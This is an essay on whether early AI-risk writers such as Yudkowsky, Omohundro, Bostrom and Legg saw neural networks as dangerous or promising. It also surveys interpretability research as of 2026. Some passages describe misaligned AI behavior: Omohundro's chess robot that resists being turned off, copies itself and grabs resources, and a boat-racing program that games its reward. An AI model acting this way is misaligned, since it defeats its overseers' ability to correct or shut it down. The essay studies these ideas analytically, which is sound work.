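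Defenders can fairly say that this scenario resembles the 2020s. The techniques are mature, powerful and largely public, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to make the results safe. Many AI researchers disagree with that last claim, so the scenario has not clearly come true. Yudkowsky made the safety objection in the chapter six years before deep networks had their first big public success, which weakens some critics' suspicion that the objection is an excuse for a failed forecast.

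He also thought nobody could add safety at the end. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He said the people running the project would need to have worked with that level of concern about safety "from the ground up".

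### Why opacity mattered so much to the plan

Engineers can often make a machine safe by listing what might go wrong and testing for it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that MIRI was already quoting in 2013, explained why this would not be enough for AGI. Its example was Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not have entered a good move for every position, and if they had, the program would have played no better than they did. So they gave up predicting its individual moves, but they had good reason to be confident that those moves would tend to win games.

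An AGI would act in far more varied situations, including some that no human has ever met. According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, its makers could not verify its behavior in every situation, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Inspecting the design might show that the system was looking for ethical solutions, even if nobody could predict which ones it would find. With an opaque network, the makers could inspect every weight and still not know what the system was trying to do. They would have to rely on tests of its behavior, which could not cover every situation.

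Repeated self-improvement makes this harder. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to understand its own design could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI depended on a process like this keeping exactly the same goal throughout. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that most such systems would try to keep their goals. Their example was Gandhi, who would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people. But Gandhi has to know what the pill does, and a program that can't predict its successor's goal might give it the wrong one by accident.

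Small errors can then add up. Let p be the chance that a rewrite changes the goal, given that all the earlier rewrites preserved it. The chance that the goal survives n rewrites is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a separate 1% chance of changing a system's goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the chance is one in a million per rewrite and the system rewrites itself a billion times, the goal's chance of surviving is practically zero. A writer on LessWrong warned against settling for a rough method that seems to have a 40% chance of working, because people who did so would never think hard enough to notice that their chance of doom was close to 100% rather than 60%. The writer thought a system might avoid a separate risk at each rewrite, since computer chips are highly deterministic. For example, a program might prove that its successor has the same goal before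 switching to it.

This explains why Yudkowsky disliked evolutionary programming, which keeps whatever code passes the tests and guarantees nothing else about it. In the 2006 passage, he complained about inexact goals only when discussing evolution, and he objected to networks because they are opaque. But it's natural to extend the complaint about inexact goals to gradient descent, which doesn't directly control what a network does outside its training examples.

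The arithmetic depends on a great many rewrites and on p, the chance of losing the goal at each rewrite, not shrinking. If p is one in a million, the goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. p might also shrink, since a smarter system might be better at checking its successor. If p starts at 10% and halves with each rewrite, the goal has about an 81% chance of surviving however many rewrites follow. AI companies have also mostly made progress by training new networks and testing each one, which is not much like a program rewriting itself a billion times. The argument about verifying what a system is trying to do fits present AI better, because it applies even to a system that never changes itself.

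### The network that learned the weather

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army wanting a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers have 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train the network on half of each set until it classifies all of them correctly. The network might only have learned those 100 special cases, so they test it on the remaining photographs, and it gets all of those right too. They give it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

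Yudkowsky used the tank-detector story to argue against Hibbard's proposal that AI should learn its values from human expressions. A network can learn something other than what its makers intended and still pass their tests, because the two coincide in all their examples. The makers discover the mistake when circumstances change. They can start again with a tank detector, but they may not get that chance with a superintelligence.

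The tank story is probably untrue. Yudkowsky himself warned that it might not be true and that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects versions going back to 1992 that disagree about almost everything. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network has learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. Nobody who tells the story cites a report of the actual project.

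The tank story most likely began with a question someone asked at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about training a network to find tanks in pictures. He said at the talk that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might just have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not tell Yudkowsky that anyone ever confirmed this.

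Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford, who published a paper in 1964 on detecting tanks in aerial photographs. In preliminary studies, their group had already planned to remove overall brightness from the images, so their system may not have been able to make the mistake. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The researchers therefore could not publish anything that might have corrected the rumor. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart printed a nearly complete version of the story in 1992.

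Similar things do happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had student workers photograph insects in alcohol, one species at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and a classifier trained on the photographs learned to distinguish the bubbles instead of the insects. But such failures are usually partial. In a 2011 study that Gwern cites, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a large drop, but the program was still far from useless.

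Gwern therefore advises people to stop telling the tank story and to worry more about systems that have the wrong objective. For example, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the targets and never finished the race. Better data would fix a tank detector but not this program, because better training would only make it better at hitting targets. This problem is closer to Yudkowsky's worry about powerful AI than the tank story he used.

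The tank story is also rather weak evidence that early AI risk writers saw neural networks as dangerous. The network in the story fails completely as soon as the customer tries it, and Gwern worries that listeners will conclude that neural networks are toys. Someone who expected little from them could have told the same story.

### Decision trees and neural networks

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave a more everyday example of opacity, in which a bank uses machine learning to decide which mortgage applications to recommend. A rejected applicant sues, claiming racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program is not given an applicant's race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten equally good applications, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

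Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that if a program is a complicated neural network, or the product of directed evolution, it might be nearly impossible to find out why it rejected an application. They thought a decision tree would be much easier to examine, because it is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question until the program reaches a decision. An auditor could follow a rejected application through the tree and might find a question about the applicant's address. The program could be rejecting people who were born or used to live in poor areas, and so discriminating by race even though it was never given anyone's race. They thought a Bayesian network, which represents how facts make one another more or less probable, would also be easier to inspect.

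"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" concludes that AI programs should be "not just powerful and scalable, but also transparent to inspection". This supports the view that neural networks were seen as powerful but unsafe, since the chapter clearly treats opacity as a fault that a powerful method could have. However, its example is about a bank. Its later discussion of superintelligence suggests that Bayesian methods are more likely than evolutionary ones to produce systems whose goals stay predictable through repeated self-improvement. The chapter calls this suggestion controversial and doesn't mention neural networks there.

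Engineers often complained about opacity. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) summarised the usual view that AI's most powerful methods were often among the hardest to inspect. Logical systems were easier to examine but less widely used. MIRI's summary included a 1996 warning by Blay Whitby that the safety problems of symbolic AI were nothing compared with those of newer software like neural networks and genetic algorithms, which seemed inscrutable almost by definition.

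MIRI also raised doubts about this ranking. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but nobody could assume the same for 100,000 of each. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't match human concepts might be no clearer than a large neural network. The other methods may have looked safer partly because people had only seen small examples of them. An AGI built from decision trees might have needed so many that nobody could read them.

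### Gwern's defence and the objections to it

In 2023 a LessWrong commenter who had long favored connectionism complained of "groupthink" against neural nets among Yudkowsky, MIRI and the forum's readers. Another said that Yudkowsky had thought neural nets wouldn't work and had admitted this in his interview with Fridman. Gwern asked which neural nets the commenter meant, since connectionism had come in several waves. Gwern had always understood Yudkowsky to believe that connectionism might work someday, which would be bad because it would be unsafe. In Gwern's account, Yudkowsky's doubt was about whether deep learning would get all the way from early successes such as AlphaGo to AGI.

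On this account, Yudkowsky was right about the danger but wrong about the timing. Gwern agreed with him about the danger but saw sooner that, after three-quarters of a century of failure, deep learning was different. Gwern attributed this to following the research literature much more closely and collecting evidence that networks keep improving as they get larger.

The defence fits the 2006 chapter well, and it explains how Yudkowsky could concede a mistake in 2023 without giving up his older warnings. But "someday" could mean the 2090s, and a person who expected networks to reach AGI that late would have had much the same reasons in 2008 to work on something else as a person who expected them never to reach it. Gwern was also describing a general impression of Yudkowsky's beliefs and quoted nothing from the 2000s in the exchange.

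The chapter can't settle this, because people often warn about things they don't expect. Yudkowsky gave no probability for his nightmare scenario, and he attributed the unfriendly AI in it to a combination of techniques. Neural networks might have been a minor part of that combination, as they were in his 2002 theory. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* described a similar possibility, in which people imitate the brain by building dozens of separate components with neural nets or evolutionary algorithms and then piecing them together.

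A writer could call neural networks "powerful" without expecting them to become generally intelligent. In the engineering literature that MIRI summarised, the word largely meant that a method made accurate predictions from data. Support vector machines were also powerful in this sense, though few people expected one to become generally intelligent. When Yudkowsky wrote about the most powerful *current* techniques, he was comparing them with the others available in 2006.

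Still, he would hardly have described a nightmare he considered impossible. The chapter is good evidence that he thought neural networks could contribute something to AGI. It is much weaker evidence that he expected them to be the main route, and he may have thought they would probably stall. The texts of 2006 to 2008 fit the view that networks were both unpromising and unsafe better than they fit either view alone.

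The commenter who favored connectionism had another objection, which applies even if Gwern is right about what Yudkowsky believed. Saying that other approaches would have been safer doesn't help much, the commenter argued, "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". Sometime between 2010 and 2014, the commenter came to believe that gradient descent with a few simple tricks is a reasonable approximation of Bayesian inference. Earlier researchers had worried that gradient descent would get stuck at poor solutions, but this turned out to be much less of a problem in very large networks. If the commenter is right, networks could already roughly do what people were waiting for a clean Bayesian design to do.

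This is a serious criticism of the advice to build AGI some other way. The alternatives received far less money and computing power than deep learning once it took off, so nobody has shown that they never had a chance. But nobody has made any of them work at a comparable level either, so the burden of proof is on those who think one would have. The criticism doesn't refute the judgement that neural networks are unsafe. If they are the only way to build AGI, people have to make them safer or not build it. In 2013 MIRI was already recommending work on making opaque methods more transparent, as well as investment in methods that were transparent to begin with.

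### How opaque networks are in 2026

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. An obvious way to start is to take a single neuron, meaning one of the units in a network's middle layers, and see what makes it respond. For years this looked hopeless. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they don't have enough neurons to give each concept its own. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate the mixture into cleaner parts. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined in a language model, even by their most generous measure.

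Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this picture was largely mistaken. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that look like jumbles make sense once you watch them develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" never appear side by side.

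Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how much weak responses count and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's workings can be described as compactly with its own neurons as with sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reported work at Anthropic on what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

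Not everyone is convinced. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treated neurons that respond to several distinct concepts as widespread and as a basic obstacle to understanding language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raised the more general problem that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. The paper called for researchers to test each explanation against definite alternatives.

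Size is another difficulty. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that relatively few neurons matter at any one time. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 in the active parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or piece of a word. So individual neurons may be readable, but larger models have more of them to read. Another user, testingthewaters (2026), noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside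 the leading companies can tell whether the Goodfire results apply to models with unpublished designs, though at least some of the results probably do.

Yudkowsky's statement that users have no idea how a network makes its decisions is therefore too strong for 2026, at least for users with the right tools. His claim that nobody could easily make networks transparent has held up much better, since it took many researchers years to get this far. Knowing what most neurons respond to also helps only somewhat in understanding what the whole system is trying to do. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. Neurons were also better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the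 purpose.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into parts people can interpret. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can learn less about such a model by reading what it writes, so they depend more on looking inside it.

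## The case that early writers took no side on the route

Opacity is a bigger problem with some methods than with others. But the early writers also argued that AI would be dangerous for reasons they meant to apply to any sufficiently powerful system, however people built it. Supporters of the neutral reading rely on this argument, and some conclude that the old remarks about neural networks never mattered much.

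That conclusion confuses the claim that the arguments for risk do not depend on the method used to build AI with the claim that the people who made those arguments had no opinion about which method would work. Someone can think AI would be dangerous however it is built and still have firm opinions about which methods are worth pursuing. For Yudkowsky, the first claim is mostly right, but the second is mostly wrong.

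### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot with the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these behaviors, because a robot can't win games while it is off, and extra computers would help it win more. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

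In "The Basic AI Drives", Steve Omohundro listed kinds of system that researchers had explored, including neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers, expert systems and Bayesian networks. He wrote that his arguments applied to any of them "as long as they are sufficiently powerful". He defined an AI as a system of any design that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. He said a sophisticated AI would foresee some of the consequences of its actions and choose the actions it expected to serve its goals best.

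The argument is general enough to cover both neural networks and theorem provers because it starts from a system's goals and what the system can foresee, without specifying how it works these out. Suppose a robot can let someone turn it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it bring about any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best meets the robot's goals, there is a 90% chance that it will choose to stay on. With 999 other outcomes instead of nine, the chance is 99.9%.

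Omohundro included neural networks in his list because his argument would apply to them if they became powerful enough, not because he expected them to succeed. The list also includes fuzzy logic, which reasons with statements that are partly true, and nobody thinks he was predicting that it would lead to AGI. The paper takes no side on method, so he deserves neither credit nor blame for what neural networks later did.

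The danger itself is less clearly independent of the method. The toy calculation assumes that the ten outcomes are equally likely, but nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Alex Turner, who later put Yudkowsky's remarks about networks side by side, led a more serious attempt in 2021 to prove that most possible goals favor keeping one's options open. Thorstad (2026) argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for almost any goal, such results don't show that AI systems would seek it at any cost to humans. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

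The method might matter a lot to this further argument. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives every living human tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. But it suggests that a network trained on human writing learns what people would object to, and there was no reason to expect this of a theorem prover.

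*A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) made the objection more directly, suggesting that whether such drives emerge depends on the system's architecture and training. Omohundro could answer that a system without goals isn't an AI in his sense. That would answer the objection, but it wouldn't show which methods produce systems his argument applies to.

### Nuts and bolts

In Effective Altruism Forum discussions of MIRI, one critic, who also cited Collier's review, complained of still having no idea when or why Yudkowsky changed his mind about symbolic AI and deep learning. The critic thought this was fundamental to MIRI's case, and that MIRI should either explain why deep learning doesn't change the case or update its arguments. The critic argued that it does change the case because the most capable systems learn from human text, which encodes human values and ways of thinking.

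In late 2025 Duncan Sabien of MIRI wrote that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been decisive for MIRI's view. According to Sabien, Yudkowsky had been saying that it is hard to give an AI the right goals even if you build it from parts you thoroughly understand. People have ended up growing AI systems rather than crafting them, which Sabien thought left even less reason for hope.

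This position is coherent, because someone who warns that you would struggle to cross a river even in a good boat hasn't predicted that you will have one. Sabien thought people often mistook MIRI's warnings of this kind for predictions. People used to say that any competent lab would keep a superintelligence disconnected from the outside world, with a few trusted employees as go-betweens. MIRI argued that even this might not be enough, but it was not forecasting that labs would be so careful.

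Others had a similar argument on LessWrong about the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which warns of disaster from "anything remotely like current techniques". A critic inferred from this phrase that deep learning had become the main source of the authors' confidence. If someone in the 19th century could have put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% by abstract reasoning alone, and seeing deep learning would raise it to 95%, then most of the worry would come from deep learning, even if something else had started it.

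A defender replied that the estimate could rise without any new opinion about deep learning's safety:

P(catastrophe soon) = P(AGI soon) × P(catastrophe | AGI soon)

The last term is the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives soon. If someone has always put that at 0.8, and better test results lead them to raise the chance of AGI arriving soon from 0.1 to 0.7, their estimate of catastrophe goes from 0.08 to 0.56. The critic answered that people who always expected AGI eventually shouldn't grow more pessimistic just because time is passing, so they must think it will now arrive by a riskier method. That doesn't quite follow, since an early arrival also leaves less time to work out how to make any kind of AGI safe. But Sabien agrees that growing AI systems makes things worse, so the method accounts for some of MIRI's pessimism. Working out how much would require an early estimate by Yudkowsky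 of the risk from AGI built some other way.

The defender also searched Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles by Yudkowsky on AI safety. A search for "deep learning" returned two results, and one for "utility function" returned five pages. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. The search is crude, but it suggests that the core arguments are not about deep learning. It doesn't show that they are neutral about the route, because a program with a utility function written into it is a particular kind of design. Defenders can reply that a utility function may just describe what an agent does, however it works internally.

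Another participant explained how the argument could be general and still imply that deep learning is bad news. On this account, Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will go well only if people have a detailed theory of how to express human values in a form a machine can pursue. They think deep learning is on course to produce superhuman ability without such a theory. The participant added that intelligent aliens who evolved elsewhere would be dangerous for much the same reasons. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum would presumably answer that such aliens wouldn't have learned from the body of human writing.

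### Was symbolic AI the alternative?

One commenter remembered the Yudkowsky of 2008 as "pretty agnostic" about which methods might lead to AGI, though he mostly or entirely ruled out approaches like Cyc. Cyc is a very pure example of symbolic AI, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form a computer can reason with.

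The commenter quoted nothing to support the first half of this memory, but the second half is easy to confirm. The second half also counts against the idea that Yudkowsky preferred symbolic AI to neural networks, which Bouchard hazily remembered from a later Facebook discussion. Loose use of the word "GOFAI" adds to the confusion. Someone in the same exchange as the commenter used it to include the methods game programs use to search through possible moves. By that standard, AlphaGo was partly GOFAI, because it combined such a search with deep networks.

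In November 2008, Yudkowsky criticized programs that reason from a database of logical statements. In his example, someone types in that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and the program prints that Socrates is mortal. The person then knocks the cup of hemlock out of Socrates's hand. Yudkowsky thought the program had done only a tiny part of the mental work. The person had picked Socrates out of a jumble of sights and sounds, judged that he belonged with other humans, and noticed that this was a good moment to ask whether he could die.

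Yudkowsky did think logic was useful for checking the design of a computer chip, because transistors almost always behave as the rules describe. If each step in a chain of reasoning is right 999 times out of 1,000, ten steps will all be right about 99% of the time, but a million steps practically never will. Rules about people and burglar alarms are much less reliable.

His example of a better tool was the Bayesian network, which a burglar alarm can illustrate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a burglary on any given day and, separately, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a small earthquake. Either will certainly set off the alarm, and nothing else will. When you hear the alarm, the chance that there has been a burglary rises to about 50%. If you then learn that there was an earthquake, it falls back to 1 in 1,000, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. If the police had already told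 you about the burglar, learning of the earthquake would not lower the chance of a burglary. Researchers in symbolic AI had struggled for years to get this behavior by adding exceptions to logical rules, whereas in a Bayesian network it follows from ordinary probability theory.

In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky criticized both symbolic AI researchers and connectionists for not understanding enough. He wrote that connectionists had spent years telling symbolic researchers that their programs weren't parallel or fuzzy enough, but never told them "There is too much you do not understand", because the same was true of connectionists. The essay's remark about a computer the size of the Moon is about evolution, not symbolic AI. But Yudkowsky gave a database of common-sense facts no better prospects than a supercomputer running neural networks.

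One piece of evidence on the other side is Yudkowsky's remark that EURISKO, a symbolic program Lenat built before Cyc, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb. But Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, and that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc ever since. Hanson objected that Lenat had learned from EURISKO that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge, and had started Cyc for that reason. Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his own essays.

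Hanson expected that AI systems could use Cyc's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing, but a commenter questioned this assumption. Language models learned from ordinary writing without first using a database like Cyc's. So the early judgement against Cyc has held up well, and it would be odd to accuse Yudkowsky of having backed that approach.

### What lies between them

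Two days before the post on logic, Yudkowsky had published *Selling Nonapples*, which explains why rejecting one approach doesn't commit anyone to its rival. In the post's example, a man whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire announces that he will build the next one from "nonwood", but he still has to choose a material. Yudkowsky was criticizing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots from many small reflexes without any central model of the world. The same argument applies to the assumption that someone who rejected neural networks must have wanted symbolic AI.

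Yudkowsky's example of a real choice was CES, a programming language by the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. It let programmers work directly with probabilities, so a robot could combine readings from several unreliable sensors. They could also leave gaps in a program for the computer to fill in from training examples, using techniques like gradient descent. Thrun wrote the program for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines of code and trained it in under two hours. He said comparable systems usually needed at least a hundred times as much code.

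So in 2008 Yudkowsky praised gradient descent in a post about how to choose an AI method. But in CES, gradient descent fills in the gaps of a program whose structure a human has designed, while in deep learning it produces nearly everything of interest. A commenter pointed out that Thrun's team had also relied heavily on learning from labelled examples for the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had elsewhere dismissed this kind of learning as unsafe, but then corrected this, because Yudkowsky's objection in the 2006 chapter was to using it to specify an AI's goals.

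CES is close to what is now called probabilistic programming. For example, a programmer might write a program that generates emails by randomly picking "junk" or "not junk" and then choosing words to match. Given a real email, the computer works backwards to the chance that it is junk. Program induction instead searches for a short program that fits the examples. If 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 10, it might find "square the number and add one". Evolutionary methods can also produce programs, but often nobody can read them. So some methods are opaque even without neural networks, while others learn from data and produce something people can check.

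### The design he hoped for

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper described a mind on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. By 2008 he wanted programmers to build in much less, but they still had to include Bayes' rule, the rule for how far evidence should change a belief. Hanson remarked that babies seem to manage without it. Yudkowsky explained that he didn't mean a written statement of the rule, only that the system should respond to evidence as the rule requires. A neural network could in principle do that, but he clearly expected programmers to build that behavior in.

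He also pictured those programmers as a small team. In the 2011 debate at Jane Street, he said that he and his colleagues tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement". The team would have some deep new insights, combine them with published ones, and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This scenario doesn't specify an algorithm, but it is very different from a company spending billions of dollars to train a network that nobody fully understands.

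MIRI's mathematical research in the 2010s, known as agent foundations, has led to a similar disagreement. Some people thought MIRI was designing a transparent AI. *My take on agent foundations*, whose author did not speak for MIRI, calls it a common misconception that the goal was to assemble an AGI from parts such as a decision theory module. Another defender compared the researchers to high-school physics students who hope to build rockets one day but know they aren't ready. On this view, MIRI had no finished design that could be wrong. It did think people should understand the basics before building AI, and deep learning companies didn't wait for that understanding.

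A commenter who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s wrote that MIRI's papers had a "Cyc smell". The complaint was about everyone who assumes that the inner workings of intelligence can be mostly readable. Somebody replied that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc for years, and that if his Bayesian approach was a mistake, it was a different one. The commenter partly accepted the correction, but argued that Bayesian methods are readable only in simple cases. A simple Bayesian spam filter works and is readable because each word adds its own bit of evidence. Recognising speech or objects takes much larger tables of numbers, which soon stop being readable. If that is right, Yudkowsky had avoided the particular mistake behind Cyc but still shared its makers' hope that the workings of intelligence could be mostly readable.

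### Having a preference and calling it incidental

"Agnostic" therefore describes Yudkowsky in 2008 only if it means that he hadn't settled on an algorithm. He avoided neural networks, ruled out Cyc, and recommended probability theory and models of cause and effect. These are leanings, and he had written in much the same spirit in his 1998 message rejecting both camps. The neutrality of Omohundro's paper doesn't show that Yudkowsky was neutral too.

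It is also too easy to call a view incidental after it has failed. If a small team with a clean Bayesian design had reached AGI first, Yudkowsky's admirers would surely have counted this as a success for his judgement, and rightly so. His preference for such designs should then count against him now that neural networks have done so much better, because otherwise nothing could ever have shown it to be wrong.

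This objection works against the claim that he had no view, but it is much weaker against the claim that the danger doesn't depend on the method. Omohundro published his list years before deep learning took off, and Yudkowsky warned that same year about AI that nobody understands, so neither was trying to excuse a failed forecast.

Sabien's version creates a problem for MIRI, however. If the method makes no difference to the danger, MIRI can't also say that growing AI systems makes things worse. If it does make a difference, then evidence that networks pick up human values from human writing must be good news, even if it isn't nearly enough.

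## What Bostrom, Legg, Hibbard and other early writers said

Nearly all the passages that critics and defenders quote are Yudkowsky's, but some people, such as the commenter who brought up AlphaGo, use them to draw conclusions about everyone who worried about AI at the time. Other early writers had quite different opinions of neural networks. Omohundro took no side. Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg thought brain-inspired networks might well lead to AGI, and Bill Hibbard wanted machines to learn human values from examples.

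### Bostrom on copying the brain

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. He started with hardware. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections that carry roughly 100 signals a second, and he assumed that each signal contains 5 bits:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as an upper limit. His lower limit was 10¹⁴, Moravec's estimate based on the computing power needed to do the work of the retina. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

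On software, Bostrom doubted that Cyc would ever impress a sceptic, and looked for methods that needed less human input. He thought a neural network might learn as a child does if engineers gave it cameras, microphones, robot limbs and a suitable initial structure, though he admitted that people might have to write much of that structure by hand. Brain research made him hopeful. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use the visual part of the brain to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that the cortex starts out fairly general-purpose, so engineers might not have to copy much of its detail.

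He was less hopeful about backpropagation. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time increased dramatically with size. It also required the error at every output, and he didn't see where such detailed feedback would come from, except in a few specialised tasks. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, might scale better, though it would at least also need some way of learning from rewards. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012.

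Bostrom was right that large networks could learn a great deal with little built-in knowledge, but wrong about how people would train them. Backpropagation scaled extremely well once computers were fast enough, and researchers found tasks in which the data supply the right answer, such as predicting the next word of a text. A deep network did win the image-recognition contest in 2012, but it was trained with backpropagation, so Bostrom deserves little credit for the date.

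Bostrom's attitude was nevertheless very different from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky joked in 2007 that decades of neural networks had produced no general intelligence. Bostrom had already argued that AI's earlier failures were weak evidence, because researchers in the 1970s had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. He also thought it "perfectly feasible" for a network of greatly simplified neurons to be intelligent. He tried to work out which features of the brain mattered and gave evidence for his answer, so his argument was more than the surface analogy that Yudkowsky later attacked. He expected that once one AI had mastered a field, others could copy its "synaptic weight-matrix" and skip the training, as companies now routinely do with trained networks.

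Bostrom did not single out neural networks as dangerous. He called it "contentious" whether programmers could guarantee that any superintelligence would be obedient or at least harmless. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence arriving early, and that he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 below 50%.

By 2014 Bostrom was less committed to a particular route. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. According to a summary by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the first chapter describes an ideal Bayesian agent, which nobody could build, as a standard for judging imperfect ones. One can judge a neural network by that standard as easily as any other program. Later in the book he warned that AI that borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a whole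 brain might be especially unsafe. In an article PsyPost carried that September, he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that nobody knew which would get there first. One was to adapt the principles of the brain, which he noted "is a neural network".

### Legg's forecasts

Legg also favored no single approach in his 2008 doctoral thesis. He wrote that Bayesian networks, artificial neural networks, reasoning engines or any of a dozen other techniques might suddenly advance, and that nobody could estimate how likely this was. He also considered simulating a brain and evolving an AI. He wrote that nobody knew what kind of program would be best to evolve, though biological evolution had produced intelligence with networks of neurons.

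A year later he was prepared to guess, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) argued that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle for much longer, since he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. He thought the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms, and he had spent the year learning what neuroscientists knew about the brain's algorithms. The evidence that brains use reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behavior according to rewards, impressed him. Leading experts told him they would understand this part of the brain within ten years.

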